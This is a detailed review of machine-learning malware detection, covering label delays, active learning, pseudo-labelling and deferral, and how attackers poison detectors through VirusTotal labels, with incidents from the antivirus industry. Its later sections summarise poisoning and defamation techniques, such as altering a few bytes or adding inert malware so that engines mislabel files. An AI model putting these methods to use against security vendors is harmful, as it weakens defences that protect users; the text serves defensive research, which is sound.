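exposure after d periods = Σₖ (number of malicious files still undetected in period k), for k = 1 to d.

A detector that misses ten files for a day each has an exposure of 10, while one that misses two files for ten days each has an exposure of 20, although it missed fewer files. Relative exposure is this sum divided by what it would have been with no detection.

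Exposure can overstate the danger from old files, because much malware stops circulating within days. Botacin and Gomes suggest that a vendor could drop inactive files from the count, but it would first have to identify them.

They used the measure to compare four arrangements, which they call pipelines:

- A classifier that nobody updates.
- A classifier with a drift detector that compares its verdicts with correct labels and triggers retraining when errors increase. The labels are available immediately.
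- The same arrangement with labels from a sandbox, which has limited capacity and therefore a queue.
- The third arrangement with a second classifier added, which supplies pseudo-labels until the sandbox's labels arrive.

The simulations used Android apps from the DREBIN dataset, sorted by date and divided into about 250 periods of 500 apps each. All the detectors had false positive rates below 1%. When labels were available immediately, retraining after drift roughly halved exposure compared with never retraining.

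Late labels removed much of the benefit of retraining. Exposure rose by 50% when labels came 81 periods late with one drift detector and 61 periods late with another. After longer delays, retraining no longer helped. Botacin and Gomes also report relative exposure for a range of delays. It rose with each increase in delay, from 49% with immediate labels to 87% with labels 80 periods late. That is a 78% increase, larger than in the first comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

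In the same comparison, late labels mainly made the detector miss more malware. Averaged over time, its detection rate fell from 42% to 11% as the delay grew from 0 to 80 periods, while precision fell only from 71% to 58%. The detector was weak even with immediate labels, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how a commercial product would perform.

Botacin and Gomes then simulated queues. A sandbox that could process 80% of the files gave about the same exposure as labels that always came 21 periods late. When the sandbox could process only half the files, the equivalent delay was 51 periods.

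Pseudo-labels helped most when correct labels were very scarce. When the sandbox could analyse only 10 of the 500 files in each period, pseudo-labels cut exposure from 72% above the ideal to 43% above it. When it could analyse 200, they raised exposure slightly, from 14% above the ideal to 22%. The worst combinations of small queues and strict rules about which files to analyse left exposure about 75% above the ideal.

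These delays are hard to convert into days, because Botacin and Gomes found no reliable data on how long vendors wait for labels, and a period in the simulation could stand for a day or a few hours. If it is a day, 81 periods is nearly three months, longer than most files are likely to spend in a queue. On the other hand, the simulated labels are always correct when they arrive. Many early labels in Miller and colleagues' data were wrong, and a wrong label can do more harm than no label.

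### How recent evaluations treat label dates

Most current rules for testing malware detectors concern the dates of files. *TESSERACT* credits Miller and colleagues with an early rule about time, but its own constraints cover only file dates and the share of malware, not label dates.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, identify five more sources of bias: the type of timestamp, the choice of training and test years, the app market, the VirusTotal threshold and the size of the dataset. They do not include the date of the labels. Of the Android datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of the resulting recommendations.

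They found that the dates on which apps appeared on Google Play matched poorly with the dates on which someone first submitted them to VirusTotal. Researchers usually measure label delay from the first submission, so if an app had already been circulating for weeks by then, the true delay was longer.

EMBER2024 shows how future labels get into a careful dataset. Its training files end on 21 September 2024, and its test files run from the next day to 14 December. Joyce and colleagues waited 90 days before looking up each file's final verdict, so they labeled the last training files no earlier than 20 December, after the test period had ended. A vendor that waited as long would have had no labels for about the last 13 of the 52 training weeks when testing began.

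The leak may be smaller than in the data of Miller and colleagues, because some of the verdicts came from earlier scans and would have been available in time. Joyce and colleagues also kept their separate test set of initially undetected malware out of the training data, so those files could not appear there with corrected labels. Files that one to four engines flagged at first and more engines flagged later could still appear in the training data with corrected labels.

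In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, a newer test plan for EMBER2024, Alharbi and Syed (2026) keep files in strict time order, remove exact duplicates and fix their settings before testing. They also plan to test a random split of the same files to measure how much it inflates the results. But both tests still use the dataset's final labels, so comparing them can show only the effect of file order. That effect accounted for one percentage point out of 20 in the experiment by Miller and colleagues.

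Retraining experiments can have the same weakness. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) followed TESSERACT's protocol on BODMAS and compared a detector trained once with one retrained every month. In the last two months, the detector trained once caught 96.2% of malware and the retrained one caught 99.5%. A vendor would gain that much only if last month's labels were already correct. The study also found that a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate produced rates of 0.35% and 0.62% in two months. It recommends monitoring how often the detector raises an alert, which a vendor can do without waiting for labels.

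Some recent work does include a labelling delay. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) treats the labels of a new batch as unknown when it arrives, and adds newly labelled files to the training data only at the next step. This is more realistic than immediate labels, although one step may be too short for the labels to settle. Amalapuram and colleagues wait one, three or eleven months before adding new files to the store of old examples that their detector keeps relearning from, because it would also keep relearning any wrong labels. A longer wait makes the labels more reliable but the files less like current malware.

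A more direct solution is to record both when each file appeared and when its label became known. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) does this for models that detect security flaws in source code. It builds a training set for each point on a timeline, using the date the code appeared and the date a public database listed the flaw. For malware, this would mean saving the verdicts every time an engine scans a file. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) does part of this by collecting both an app's first VirusTotal report and a later reanalysis.

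Researchers need both the old labels and the new ones to test a detector. Ceschin and colleagues recommend delayed evaluation, in which researchers wait for labels to settle before scoring a detector's verdicts. The training labels should be the ones available at the time, even if they later turned out to be wrong. Sophos describes keeping a history of labels so that its researchers can roll the data back to an earlier date. EMBER2024's published metadata give the date of each file's latest scan and the share of engines that flagged it then, which isn't enough to reconstruct the label a vendor would have had in the first week.

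## How defenders spend a limited labelling budget

A vendor can't have an expert examine every new file, so it has to choose a few. Some labels improve a detector much more than others. Labelling the first example of a new malware family can help the detector recognise many later files, whereas one more copy of known malware adds almost nothing.

Defenders usually choose which files to label through active learning, in which the model helps make the selection. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique for countering concept drift, but notes that it is slow and expensive because experts still have to supply the labels.

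### Choosing the least certain files

In active learning, the vendor trains a detector on labelled files and uses it to score a new batch of unlabelled ones. A rule called a query strategy then picks files from the batch until it reaches the budget B. Analysts label those files, the vendor adds them to the training data and retrains the detector, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

The best-known query strategy is uncertainty sampling. If p(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that file x is malicious, the strategy picks

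x* = the unlabelled file with the smallest |p(x) − 0.5|,

then the next closest, and so on. Suppose three files have estimates of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.08. Uncertainty sampling picks the second, because the detector could easily be wrong about it and its label will help to place the decision boundary. The labels of the other two would probably just confirm the detector's predictions.

For a detector that compares a score s(x) with a threshold t, the corresponding rule picks the files with the smallest |s(x) − t|. The two rules can select different files. If a vendor sets t high to avoid false alarms, files near the threshold are much more likely to be malicious than benign.

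Both rules miss files that the detector misclassifies with high confidence. They rank an evasive file with an estimate of 0.02 among the least useful to label, although its true label would be very informative. Many systems therefore also select files that differ from the training data, using the same kinds of measures as drift detectors.

### Reviewing likely malware that would otherwise count as benign

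Uncertainty sampling was designed for cases where people are the only source of labels. In malware detection, antivirus engines also give a verdict on nearly every file, though these verdicts are often wrong for new malware. Miller and colleagues built a query strategy that takes the verdicts into account, in the same study that measured the effect of late labels.

Their system counts a training file as malicious if the antivirus engines agree that it is, or if the current detector gives it a score above a high cut-off. Of the remaining files, the B with the highest scores go to a reviewer, and the rest count as benign.

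Since unreviewed files end up with the label "benign", a review changes a file's label only if the reviewer finds malware. The expected number of labels corrected by reviewing a set of files is therefore

Σ P(malicious | x), summed over the reviewed files,

which is largest when the reviewer gets the files most likely to be malicious. Suppose that 80% of the files just below the cut-off are malicious. Ten reviews there would correct eight labels on average, while ten reviews of files with a probability of 0.5 would correct only five.

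Benign verdicts from the reviewer also help to stop the next detector from flagging similar programs. Reviewed files make up a small part of the training data, so Miller and colleagues gave extra weight to those the reviewer had found benign.

With 80 reviews a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the whole system's detection rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of uncertainty sampling. This gain is the combined effect of three changes: relying on the engines when they agree that a file is malicious, letting the detector relabel the files with the highest scores, and reviewing the most suspicious of the rest. The last change, the new selection rule, might gain much less without the other two.

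Miller and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Nissim and colleagues to send reviewers more malware. The reviewers did see more of it, but the resulting detectors were at most about one point better than with uncertainty sampling, and sometimes worse. The experiments also assigned files to artificial "days" at random, so they couldn't show how the strategies would cope with new attacks. Favouring likely malware probably helps most when another source, such as the antivirus engines, labels the remaining files reasonably well.

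### The return on more reviews

Miller and colleagues simulated human reviewers by revealing a file's gold label whenever the system selected that file for review. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware with no reviews, 77% with an average of 10 reviews a day and 89% with an average of 80 a day.

The first ten daily reviews added 0.5 percentage points each, and the next 70 only about 0.17 each. More than 80 reviews a day would have helped very little, because even immediate gold labels for every training file gave only 91%. A vendor that can afford only a few reviews should still make them, because the first few help the most.

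These results assume that reviewers are always right. When the simulated reviewers recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign files, detection with 80 reviews was 82%. These errors reduced the gain from reviewing from 17 percentage points to 10. Real errors could lower detection more, because the simulated reviewers were equally likely to miss any malicious file. Analysts are more likely to miss well-disguised malware, and may mislabel a whole family in the same way. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work.

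Reviews also helped the detector catch malware that no engine had flagged when it first appeared. The data contained 6,873 such files. With 80 reviews a day and a threshold that gave a 0.1% false positive rate overall, the detector caught 32% of them, or about 2,200. On benign files that no engine had flagged at first, its false positive rate was 0.2%, twice the overall rate, which amounted to about 120 false alarms in 61,213 files.

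The sample contained only about 1,200 distinct files a day, so 80 reviews a day covered about 6.6% of them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2014 report that the security company McAfee received more than 300,000 files a day. They don't extend their budget to that scale, but covering the same share would take roughly 20,000 reviews a day. That would require 250 analysts at six minutes per file, or about 2,500 at one hour per file.

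A vendor could probably manage with fewer labels. Miller and colleagues suggest training on only part of the data, and a detector trained on their small sample still outperformed the engines on VirusTotal. They also suggest grouping similar files so that reviewers don't label near-duplicates. But a small sample contains fewer examples of rare malware, and attackers try to make their files look different, so neither suggestion fully solves the problem.

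### Training on the detector's own predictions

Recent work mostly uses Android apps and a fixed number of labels per month. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) provided an important starting point in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They repeatedly updated a neural network with newly labelled apps, training it to place apps from the same malware family close together. They chose to label apps that fit poorly with the network's own predictions, and reported the best results in the literature for a budget of 1% of apps.

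Their method doesn't use the other 99%, but pseudo-labelling does, by treating the detector's confident predictions as labels. The simplest form labels an app "malicious" if p(x) is at least some threshold τ, labels it "benign" if 1 − p(x) is at least τ, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. This requires no expert time or waiting.

A detector trained on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, can learn its own mistakes. Suppose 20 benign training files share a feature pattern, and a new malware family copies it. A detector that follows the majority labels the first 100 files of the family benign with high confidence, and the vendor adds them to the training data with that label. Analysts later examine another 30 files of the family and correctly label them malicious. Only 30 of the 150 training files with this pattern are then labelled malicious, so the next detector still misses the family.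 Without the pseudo-labels, the count would be 30 of 50, and the next detector would flag the family.

Researchers call it self-poisoning when a detector gets worse by training on its own wrong predictions. *ADAPT* describes how DroidEvolver, which updated itself using only its own predictions as labels (pseudo-labels), suddenly collapsed in performance when a later study tested it with realistic proportions of malware. Another self-training method, which *ADAPT* tested on EMBER, a set of Windows files from 2018, flagged 92% of benign files as malware.

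ADAPT, the method that the paper proposes, tries to limit this by using separate thresholds for the two classes. If τ is the old threshold for a class and μ is the detector's average confidence in that month's predictions of the class, the new threshold is

τ′ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where λ controls the speed of adjustment. With τ = 0.70, μ = 0.80 and λ = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.75.

On one dataset, tuning set the starting thresholds at 0.96 to 0.98 for benign apps but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malicious ones. The difference makes sense because malware authors try to make their apps look benign, whereas the developers of benign apps have no reason to imitate malware. A benign prediction therefore needs higher confidence to be trusted than a malicious one. The lower threshold for malware lets in more benign apps mislabelled as malicious, and in the experiments this problem grew after about four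 years.

ADAPT also trains on altered copies of the files and on blends of two files with blended labels. The blends reduce the detector's overconfidence, so its high-probability predictions are more often correct.

Without any new labels, ADAPT raised the F1 score of a decision-tree model from 44.9% to 57.1% on Android apps from 2020 and 2021. Retraining the same model on correct labels for every app gave 68.3%, so ADAPT's pseudo-labels closed about half the gap. On APIGraph, a dataset of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, they closed about 60% of the corresponding gap for a neural network. The tree model gained only 0.4 and 1.2 points on two Windows datasets, where it already scored above 92%.

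A few real labels helped more than ADAPT's pseudo-labels. With 50 randomly chosen labels a month, the tree model reached 62.5% on the newer Android apps. It reached 81.3% when the 50 labels went to the apps it was least certain about, and adding ADAPT raised this only to 81.7%. On APIGraph, adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels to active learning improved the result by 0.7 points. The pseudo-labels cut the share of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.6%, but more than doubled the false positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%. A vendor with a strict limit on false alarms might well prefer the detector without pseudo-labels.

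### Combining pseudo-labels with active learning

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of label from the start. It adapts FixMatch, an image recognition method that trains a model to give the same answer for slightly and heavily altered versions of the same input. CITADEL represents an app as a list of ones and zeros, and flips each digit with a probability of 1% for the slight version and 5% for the heavy one. If the detector is at least 95% confident about the slight version, its prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the heavy version.

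Training a detector to give a heavily altered version of an app the same verdict it gave a slightly altered version can teach it about new features. Suppose a malicious app has a familiar suspicious feature and a new one that the detector has never used. The detector recognises the slightly altered version by the familiar feature. If the heavily altered version has lost that feature, the detector can reproduce its verdict only by relying on what remains, including the new feature. But if the first verdict was wrong, the detector will learn to associate the remaining features with the wrong label.

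Each month, CITADEL selects the apps with the highest values of

(1 − M) + D + (1 − C).

Here M is the margin between the two class probabilities, D is the distance to the nearest labelled app in the detector's internal representation, and C is the detector's confidence in its prediction. The system first rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the batch.

With only two classes, the three criteria that Haque and colleagues present as complementary amount to two. If the detector's confidence is c, the other class has a probability of 1 − c, so the margin is c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1. The margin is just the confidence rescaled, so the formula counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

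CITADEL outperformed earlier systems. With 400 labels a month, it reached an F1 score of 93.5% on APIGraph, compared with 92.4% for the method of Chen, Ding and Wagner. On LAMDA, which covers 2013 to 2025, CITADEL scored 77.7% and the older method 43.0%. The older method scored low on LAMDA because it flagged about 90% of benign apps. CITADEL flagged 2.3%, which is still many times the rate the antivirus industry accepts.

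Both papers also tested simpler versions, which shows how much the choice of files contributed. The table gives F1 scores in percent. For CITADEL, all three columns include training on pseudo-labels, while for ADAPT only the last one does.

| System and test data | Labels per month | Random choice | Most uncertain files | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, Android 2020–2021 | 50 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
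| ADAPT, APIGraph | 50 | 79.2 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| CITADEL, APIGraph | 400 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| CITADEL, LAMDA | 400 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
| CITADEL, Android apps with MaMaDroid features | 400 | 27.8 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

In every row, replacing random choice with plain uncertainty sampling added 9 to 40 points, while the rest of each full method added at most 2.2. Vendors who already select files by uncertainty can therefore expect only modest gains from either system. In the CITADEL tests, selecting by distance alone did about as well as selecting by uncertainty, so the exact rule may matter less than having a sensible one.

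The choice of model can matter more than the query strategy. In *ADAPT*'s tests on the newer Android apps, Chen, Ding and Wagner's neural network reached 68.5% with 50 well-chosen labels a month. The ordinary tree model with uncertainty sampling scored about 13 points higher.

### Learning when to defer

The methods above choose files for labelling after the detector has classified them. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that can classify an app as benign or malicious, or defer it to an analyst. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which action to take from rewards and penalties.

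A correct verdict earns a reward R, and a wrong one a penalty of the same size. R is about ten times as large for malware as for benign apps, because only about a tenth of the apps are malicious, and it is larger for more recent apps. The reward for deferring depends on the verdict the detector would otherwise have given. With a fixed cost k for each deferral, it is

−k − 10R if that verdict would have been right, and −k + 0.1R if it would have been wrong.

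For a malicious app with R = 10 and k = 0.1, the detector loses 100.1 points for a needless deferral, while a useful one gains it 0.9 points and avoids the 10-point penalty for a wrong verdict. The heavy penalty for needless deferrals stops the detector from sending every app to analysts. When McFadden and colleagues let the detector defer but did not reward useful deferrals, it never deferred.

DRMD was tested on two Android datasets, one from 2014 to 2018 and one from 2021 to 2023, with two feature sets each. Scores are F1 averaged over time. With no new labels and no deferrals, DRMD beat the best conventional detector by 5.2 points on average, but lost by 3.7 in one of the four cases. The most complete version, which learned when to defer and also had a monthly labelling budget, won in 41 of 48 settings. Its average lead across all 48 was 12.3 points.

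Results varied widely around the average. Many of the biggest gains came with the smaller feature set, where the conventional detectors did very badly. On the older dataset with the larger feature set, DRMD fell behind by 7 to 11 points when the budget was 400 labels a month. McFadden and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though the number of settings makes the general pattern more reliable than any single result.

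The number of deferrals was also hard to control. When deferred apps were the only source of new labels, the detector deferred as few as three apps a month in one setting and as many as 947 in another. Three labels are too few to keep up with drift, while 947 may be more than analysts can handle. The labelling budget partly solved this by adding uncertain apps when the detector deferred too few, and using only some of the deferred apps for retraining when it deferred too many. But analysts still have to deal with every deferred app, including those not used for retraining.

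In these tests, the benefit of extra labels also fell quickly as the budget grew. On the older dataset with the larger feature set, the first 50 labels a month raised DRMD's score from 58.0% to 71.4% when it could not defer. Another 350 a month raised it only to 73.4%.

The published scores of these systems aren't directly comparable. ADAPT and CITADEL both use the Android apps from 2019 to 2021 that Chen, Ding and Wagner collected, but ADAPT removed duplicates first, which left 3,786 malicious apps, while CITADEL used 10,200. The labelling budgets are also larger than they look. APIGraph contains about 3,800 apps per month, so 400 labels cover more than a tenth of a month's apps, and 50 cover 1.3%.

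All these experiments also give the selected apps their final labels in time for the next round of training. A vendor's analysts would need to work quickly and make almost no mistakes to match that. Both Haque and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues assume that real analysts can handle 80 files a day, a figure taken from the budget that Miller and colleagues simulated.

### When attackers influence the selection

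Attackers write many of the files that a vendor chooses from for labelling, so they can try to influence the choice. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because constant attempts at evasion create a constant need for new labels. But they warned that active learning adds assumptions that an opponent can violate and worsens some existing weaknesses.

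One such assumption is that the unlabelled files are a fair sample of what the detector will face. *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (David Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the attack in the 2014 paper exploits this assumption. The attacker knows that the defender uses uncertainty sampling, so in each round the attacker adds an example close to the current decision boundary, where the defender will select it for labelling. The example is designed to reduce accuracy as much as possible once it is labelled.

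David Miller and colleagues object that the attacker in this example knows too much, including the exact detector after every round and the true distribution of the data. The example also has only two features, and with thousands of features an attacker would need many more queries to find the boundary. They add that the attack seems to need a labeller who makes mistakes. A person who isn't sure about a strange sample can decline to label it, and an anomaly detector might remove it first.

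They then showed that a similar attack can work even if every label is correct. Their attacker still knows the detector and the data, but no longer knows the true distribution. In a test with two features, the attack tilted the boundary and reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, and then the detector recovered. In a second test, a detector learned to tell handwritten fives from sixes using 784 pixels, and the attack delayed learning much more. Uncertainty sampling, the best strategy in that test without an attack, became the worst under attack because it selected the attacker's example every time.

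Their defence makes the selection less predictable. With probability q, the defender picks the example that should improve the detector most, and otherwise the most uncertain one. Under attack, accuracy improved as q rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and without an attack the mixture reduced accuracy only a little. Purely random selection also resisted the attack, but the detector learned less well from it when there was no attack.

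This evidence is encouraging but limited. Neither test used malware, and both started with only ten labelled training examples. The attacker always added the example with the lowest expected benefit to the detector, while the defence often picked the one with the highest, so they rarely chose the same example. An attacker who knew about the mixture could choose examples that look useful by both measures, but David Miller and colleagues didn't test this.

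A simpler attack would be to waste the analysts' time. Suppose a vendor receives 1,200 ordinary files a day and reviews the 80 with the highest scores below the cut-off. An attacker who submits 800 harmless files that score just below the cut-off could take up all 80 reviews. If the vendor used 16 of those reviews on files picked at random from all 2,000, about ten would still go to ordinary files. Grouping similar files would help more, unless the attacker had made all 800 look different.

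Attackers can also exploit methods that select unusual files for labelling. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that planted examples can imitate a new trend, so that the system adapts to a change that isn't happening. During a real change, planted examples can provide contradictory information and slow adaptation. Selecting files by several criteria may make these attacks harder, because attacks on a malware classifier work differently against a drift detector, as Yang, Lie and Papernot found. Haque and colleagues expect their combined score to reduce the risk but didn't test it against an attacker.

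Chen, Ding and Wagner regard poisoning as an unsolved problem for every active learning method, including their own. An attacker could submit malicious apps designed so that their selector is likely to choose them. Analysts would correctly label these apps as malware, but training on them could gradually move the decision boundary so that other malware gets through. Checking the labels more carefully would not help, because they are already correct. He, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification*, are somewhat more optimistic and cite work in which active learning helped to reduce the effects of poisoning. Analysts see some of the attacker's files while labelling, which gives them a chance to notice a pattern.

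Active learning also relies on honest and competent labellers. A vendor can reasonably assume this of its own analysts, though malware can mislead them. The assumption is riskier when labels come from customers or volunteers, because an attacker can join them. A wrong label also does more damage than it would in a random sample, because active learning picks files for their influence on the detector. Having several people label each file reduces the risk if they make mistakes independently, but using two labellers per file halves the number of files the budget covers.

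## How attackers corrupt labels and training data

An attacker can get a wrong label into the training data without being one of the labellers. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, and many vendors and researchers take both files and labels from there. An attacker who knows what antivirus engines react to can therefore choose the file and influence its label.

### Ways to poison a detector

Most poisoning attacks on malware detectors take one of three forms.

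| Attack | File the attacker submits | Label it receives | Intended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled malware | Malware altered so that antivirus engines miss it | Benign, which is wrong | The next detector misses this malware |
| Defamation | A harmless program altered so that engines flag it | Malicious, which is wrong | The next detector flags the original program, or harmless programs in general |
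| Backdoor | A harmless program with a hidden pattern added | Benign, which is correct | The next detector misses malware that contains the pattern |

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, write the attacker's problem as an optimisation. If D is the vendor's ordinary training data, the attacker

chooses a set of files P to maximise E(f), where f is the detector that best fits D and P together.

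E measures the errors the attacker wants. If E covers all files, the attack makes the detector less accurate overall, and the vendor will probably notice. The detector can stay accurate on everything else if E covers only one chosen program, so ordinary tests may not reveal the attack.

Poisoning is harder to aim than evasion because the vendor hasn't yet trained the detector that the attacker wants to influence. The poisoned files also have to reach the vendor, pass its checks and make up enough of the training data to affect the detector. But a backdoor planted this way can protect many later pieces of malware, whereas an attacker using evasion may have to work on each one separately.

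### False verdicts in the antivirus industry

Antivirus companies have shown by experiment how easily a false verdict spreads. Reuters reported in 2015 that Kaspersky had created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it regarded them as malicious, in an experiment it made public in 2010. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared the files dangerous. In its response to the story, Kaspersky Lab (2015) says there were 20 files. Both figures could be right if the company flagged only half and kept the rest for comparison.

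Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway. A week later half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web had never called them malicious.

A dataset builder who required five flags could have labelled such files as malware. Requiring the flags to come from companies without business ties would not necessarily have helped, because a company can copy a rival's verdict without an agreement.

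Someone soon exploited this weakness on a larger scale. Kaspersky says that in November 2012 an unknown party manipulated it into wrongly classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious. In March 2013 many Microsoft customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that it took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had put bad code into a legitimate file, and Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious. The ordinary printer code looked so similar that the program blocked it too.

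Batchelder's team later found thousands of harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of such files about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013. Its former technology chief said the waves stopped after the company set up special filters and improved its detection engine.

Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters anonymously that the company had spent more than ten years secretly tricking rivals into flagging good files, partly because its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, felt that smaller companies were copying its work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to defend Kaspersky, also doubted them, but he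 wasn't neutral because Dr.Web had run a similar experiment.

Several companies reported receiving altered files, which is good evidence that the attacks happened, but nobody has publicly established who carried them out. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to share what they knew, and two years later Kaspersky Lab wrote that the culprit was still unknown.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a later case in its entry "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples within a short time. The samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same compile time. Someone had made them from one original file, using a program that rewrites code automatically. Some of the samples could not run,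 but antivirus engines still assigned them to the family.

An early text of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further, saying that most of the variants would not run and that they poisoned the data that learned models use to recognise the family. Neither version reports tests of a detector before and after the flood. MITRE lists no references for the entry and gives the actor as unknown. The flood put misleading files into a shared collection, but it is unclear whether anyone intended to poison a detector, or succeeded. Someone testing a code-rewriting program could have left the same traces.

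### Labels that depend on a few bytes

A signature-based antivirus engine may flag a file because of one short pattern. A learned detector usually summarises much more of the file, so changing a few bytes hardly affects the features it computes. An attacker can therefore reverse a file's label while leaving its features almost the same.

Suppose a vendor's training data contain one copy of a harmless program, correctly labelled benign. An attacker makes 20 nearly identical versions that antivirus engines flag, and the vendor collects them all. The data now contain 20 malicious labels and one benign label at almost the same point in feature space. A detector that follows the majority will flag the harmless original.

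Lan and colleagues tested the first step on Android apps. They added a small piece of known malware to benign apps, in a place where it did nothing and common feature extractors don't look. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections from 62 engines. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps repackaged without malware, and no engine flagged any of them, so the added malware must have caused the detections. The researchers then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack on their own copy of the data.

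The simulated attack targeted a single app, TikTok. Five slightly different versions labelled as malware, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make three detectors flag the genuine app at a false positive rate of 1%. These versions existed only as lists of feature values. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what vendors need, the attack with 10 or 50 versions succeeded only half the time against a decision-tree model, and less often against the other two detectors.

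Attacks on the whole detector worked less well than the paper's abstract suggests. Lan and colleagues write that various models suffer "Denial of Service" when 1% of the training samples are poisoned. On the larger dataset, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut a neural network's detection rate from 54.9% to 43.3%. But the tree model's rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%, which is well within the variation between repeated runs. With 20% of the data poisoned, the tree model still caught 71.8% of the malware. A vendor can therefore reduce the damage considerably by choosing a more resistant model.

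*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Windows programs and to malware passed off as benign. Its attacker knows nothing about the learned detector and can only submit files and see the antivirus engines' verdicts. The researchers ran 13 engines themselves. By changing fewer than one byte in 10,000 on average, they made a single engine miss malware it had recognised in 91% of cases. For ten of the engines, they also got harmless programs flagged in 86% of cases, but they found no effective pattern for the other three.

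They then chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets, and made altered versions whose combined label from the 13 engines was wrong. They added these to the training data of eight learned detectors, which used very different features, including byte counts, instruction sequences and images made from the files. After training, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the original targets (96.66% of the malware and 87.50% of the benign programs). Their average F1 score on other files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%, so a vendor's usual tests would not have revealed the attack.

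The poisoned files for each target made up 0.06% of the training set, or about 100 of roughly 170,000 files. The files for all 60 targets together made up 3.711%. With only five files per target, the success rate was 56.25%. A vendor that trains on 100 million files would need to collect 60,000 altered versions of a single target to reach 0.06%, although the study doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number matters.

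These results come from a controlled setting in which every poisoned file reaches the vendor with its false label. The researchers also submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware samples to VirusTotal, which runs roughly 70 engines. The average number of detections for the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.90, enough for them to be labelled malware under most labelling rules. For the malware, it fell from 52.40 to 29.43, so the altered files would still have been labelled correctly. The test supports defamation as a practical attack, but doesn't show that an attacker can get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* suggests that small changes aimed at all the engines might achieve this, but offers only a rough estimate.

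An attacker would also gain less from mislabelled malware than one might expect from the 96.66%. The poisoned detector misses the original malware, but antivirus engines still recognise that file by its signatures, so a product that combines signatures with a learned detector would probably still block it. The attack would be more useful against a learned detector that works alone. It would also be more useful if the errors extended to new malware with similar features, but the study didn't test this.

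### Mislabelled malware and the alarm threshold

A poisoned detector may catch less malware even if it distinguishes malicious files from benign ones almost as well as before. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated a vendor that keeps adding new files to its training data. The attacker knows which features the vendor uses but not its model or private data. The researchers trained a substitute detector on public data, altered working malware so that the substitute classified it as benign, and added the altered files to the vendor's training set. They assumed that the vendor would label these files benign.

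The lightest alterations did the most damage. With 2.85% of the training data poisoned, the detector's measurements changed as follows.

| Measure | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| False positive rate | 0.0320 | 0.0092 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 |
| ROC AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 |

ROC AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one. The AUC hardly changed, so the detector still ranked files almost as well as before. But the threshold was much higher, so the detector flagged fewer files of both kinds. Out of 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, it would miss about 870 more malicious ones and raise about 230 fewer false alarms.

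False labels can lead a vendor to raise its detection threshold. For example, a vendor has 1,000 benign files and sets the threshold at 0.6, so that only five of them score above it. Then 30 malicious files with scores between 0.6 and 0.9 enter the collection with benign labels. The vendor now appears to have 35 false alarms and has to raise the threshold to about 0.85 to get back to five. All malware that scores between 0.6 and 0.85 then goes undetected, although no file's score has changed.

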